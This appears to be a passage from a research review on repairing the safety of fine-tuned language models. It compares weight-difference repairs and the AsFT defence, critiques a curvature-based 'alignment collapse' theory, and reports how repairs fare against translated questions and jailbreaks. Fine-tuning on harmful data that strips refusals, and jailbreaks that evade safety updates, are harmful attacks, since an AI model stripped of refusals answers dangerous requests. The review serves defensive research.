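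| RESTA | Llama-2-7B-chat, full | HarmfulQA | 10.6% → 1.5% | Five-task average: 49.7 → 49.7 |
| Averaging | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | Often near the aligned model | Four tasks: similar or better |
| MergeAlign | Llama-3-8B, medical | BeaverTails | 32.2% → 0.3% | Medical average: 61.4 → 61.3 |
| MergeAlign | Llama-3-8B, financial | BeaverTails | 20.3% → 0.3% | Financial average: 74.5 → 74.1 |
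| LSSF | Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | AdvBench | 96% → 0% | Accuracy: 63% → 64% |
| RESTA | Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | AdvBench | 96% → 67% | Accuracy: 63% → 25% |
| LSSF | Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | AdvBench | 80% → 0% | Accuracy: 68% → 68% |
| RESTA | Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | AdvBench | 80% → 6% | Accuracy: 68% → 63% |
| Selected weights | 125 versions of five models | BeaverTails | 33.3% → 1.7% | Five tasks: 2.9% lower on average |

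### Does RESTA change too many weights?

Yang, Tao and colleagues criticise RESTA for changing too many weights, which they say inevitably hurts task performance. In their tests, RESTA came close to their own method on safety but reduced performance far more on three of the five tasks. Zhou and colleagues also found a large drop in task performance for Llama-3.1-8B, though a much smaller one for Qwen2.5-7B in classification.

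These experiments do show damage, but the number of changed weights can't fully explain it. Averaging moves every weight that fine-tuning moved, and adding a low-rank matrix generally changes every weight in a layer, yet neither did comparable harm. The length and direction of the step probably matter more. Yang, Tao and colleagues found that RESTA's default settings didn't produce an effective safety vector for their models, so they trained the unsafe copy for longer and adjusted more of its weights. That probably made the vector longer, and a smaller γ might have done less harm. Comparing the repairs at equal step lengths would help settle this.

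### Using the difference as an anchor

A defence that works during fine-tuning could make repair unnecessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the difference between the aligned and base models as an anchor. They split the weight change from fine-tuning into a part along this difference and a part perpendicular to it, then penalise the perpendicular part:

loss = task loss + strength × (length of the perpendicular part)²

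Their reason is that models tolerated much longer steps along the anchor direction than towards a model fine-tuned on harmful data. The ratio was 13 for Llama-2, 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call this a "narrow safety basin", in which a model stays safe as long as it keeps close to the anchor direction.

When Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned to classify news on data containing between 0% and 20% harmful examples, an average of 4.1% of its answers were unsafe with AsFT and 21.5% without it. Accuracy was about the same. With no harmful examples, the rates were 1.6% and 2.4%, so there was little damage to prevent, and the results are mainly about contaminated data. Defences designed for contaminated data can backfire on clean data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports an attack success rate of 99% in one benign setting with Vaccine, an earlier defence.

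The geometric explanation for AsFT is less convincing. The researchers measured a cosine similarity with the anchor of about 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for their random directions, and they take this as a sign that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the anchor. But two random directions among seven billion weights should have a similarity of about 0.00001, so 0.0006 is not unusually low. Almost every random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the anchor, yet Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes.

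A simpler explanation is that AsFT keeps the model close to the aligned checkpoint. If the anchor is a single line, an update with a similarity of 0.0006 to it lies almost entirely in the part that AsFT penalises. Penalising the part along the anchor instead did not improve safety, which makes sense if that part was tiny. An equally strong penalty on the whole weight change would be a natural control for testing this explanation. Lisa, another defence that limits how far the weights move, left 14.5% of answers unsafe, but it also alternates between two training phases, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of limiting movement.

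The penalty also doesn't apply to movement along the anchor in either direction, including back towards the base model, so it relies on fine-tuning not to push the weights that way.

### The alignment-collapse argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it initially avoids every safety-sensitive direction. Gradient descent follows the slope of the task loss, which changes as the weights move, so the path can later bend into those directions.

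Their proof measures safety by the log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. It assumes that the aligned model starts with exactly the ideal probabilities, although they say weaker assumptions are enough. It also assumes smooth loss functions and infinitely small training steps, and it applies only near the aligned checkpoint. Within that setting, it requires three conditions:

- Nearly all of the model's sensitivity lies in a few directions of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's probabilities change when its weights move.
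- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss bends the path into them with an acceleration of at least γ, a different quantity from RESTA's γ.

Movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, then grows at least as fast as γt²/2, where t is training time. Squaring this movement and halving it gives the loss of safety:

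loss of safety ≈ γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so safety could look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

The two steps don't fully establish this fourth-power law. The formula for the loss of safety omits an error that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Suppose refusals depend on x − y², where x and y are two weights that start at zero. At the start, only x is a sensitive direction. If fine-tuning raises y to t and curvature raises x to t², the model has drifted into the sensitive direction as the theory predicts, but x − y² is still zero, so refusals haven't changed. Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so the law may often hold. But Springer and colleagues call the damage "inevitable", and the three conditions don't guarantee it.

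Their experiments test only parts of the theory. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100, so some of this concentration comes from the method. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally larger for datasets that damaged safety more, with one exception. After LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Llama's harmfulness score also stayed at about 1.1 out of 5 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics, so not all fine-tuning made the models less safe.

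The experiments measured neither γ nor the growth of damage over time. The researchers say calculating the curvature term still takes too much computation. Overlap at the end of training could also arise if the path headed into the sensitive directions from the start.

Other studies give curvature a role without testing the fourth-power law. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines how the small model Pythia-70M forgets fine-tuned behaviour when it is trained on pretraining data again. It finds that curvature plays a larger part in this forgetting when less pretraining data was mixed into the fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning sharpens curvature in late layers, which affect whether a model refuses a request it recognises as harmful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep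 the overall shape of their loss on harmful content. It concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it, which would help explain why repairs can work.

The argument is a stronger objection to defences that check only the first gradient than to AsFT. AsFT penalises the accumulated weight change at every step, so if the path bends away from the anchor, the penalty grows and pulls the weights back. But the anchor is fixed, and the sensitive directions may rotate as the model trains. Springer and colleagues didn't test AsFT, and AsFT's results don't show whether curvature caused the damage that AsFT prevented.

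### New questions and unfamiliar attacks

A repaired model may refuse the kinds of request used to build the repair and still be less safe than the original on other kinds. There is fairly good evidence that repairs also work on new questions asked directly. RESTA worked on question sets that were not used to make its vector. Yang, Tao and colleagues used BeaverTails prompts for their repair and tested some models on a separate set, HEx-PHI. Training only on harmful examples had raised the average share of HEx-PHI questions answered to 69.3%, and the repair reduced it to 1.3%.

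Translated questions are a harder test. Bhardwaj and colleagues put CATQA into Vietnamese and tested the models fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions. After LoRA, these models answered 53.6% of the questions, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama-2-7B-chat. RESTA lowered this to 27.4%, so the models were still much less safe than the original. It had reversed 60% of the increase, about the same as the 63% for the same models in English. In Chinese it reversed only 44%. After full fine-tuning, the figures were 61% in Vietnamese and 79% in English. (The published Chinese scores for RESTA after full fine-tuning are identical to the Vietnamese scores after LoRA, so they are probably a copying error.)

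Jailbreaks could be even harder to defend against. In Jain and colleagues' small networks, successful jailbreaks barely activated the safety update. A vector made from direct questions might therefore restore refusals of those questions but do little against disguised ones. Farn and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say AsFT held up against two jailbreak techniques, but give no figures in the main paper.

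Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on one collection of jailbreaks, took the low-rank part of the resulting safety vector and added it to the original model. Its refusal rate on a separate collection of jailbreaks rose from 81% to 92%. Its score for following precise instructions stayed at about 82%, whereas adding the whole vector cut it to 35%. Adding a weight difference can evidently transfer some resistance to jailbreaks, but this vector came from jailbreak training, and the model receiving it hadn't lost any safety. To find out whether a repair restores the original level of protection, researchers would need to test the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired versions of a model on the same jailbreaks, all unlike the data used for the repair. They would also need to test harmless requests, in case the repaired model was refusing more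 of everything.
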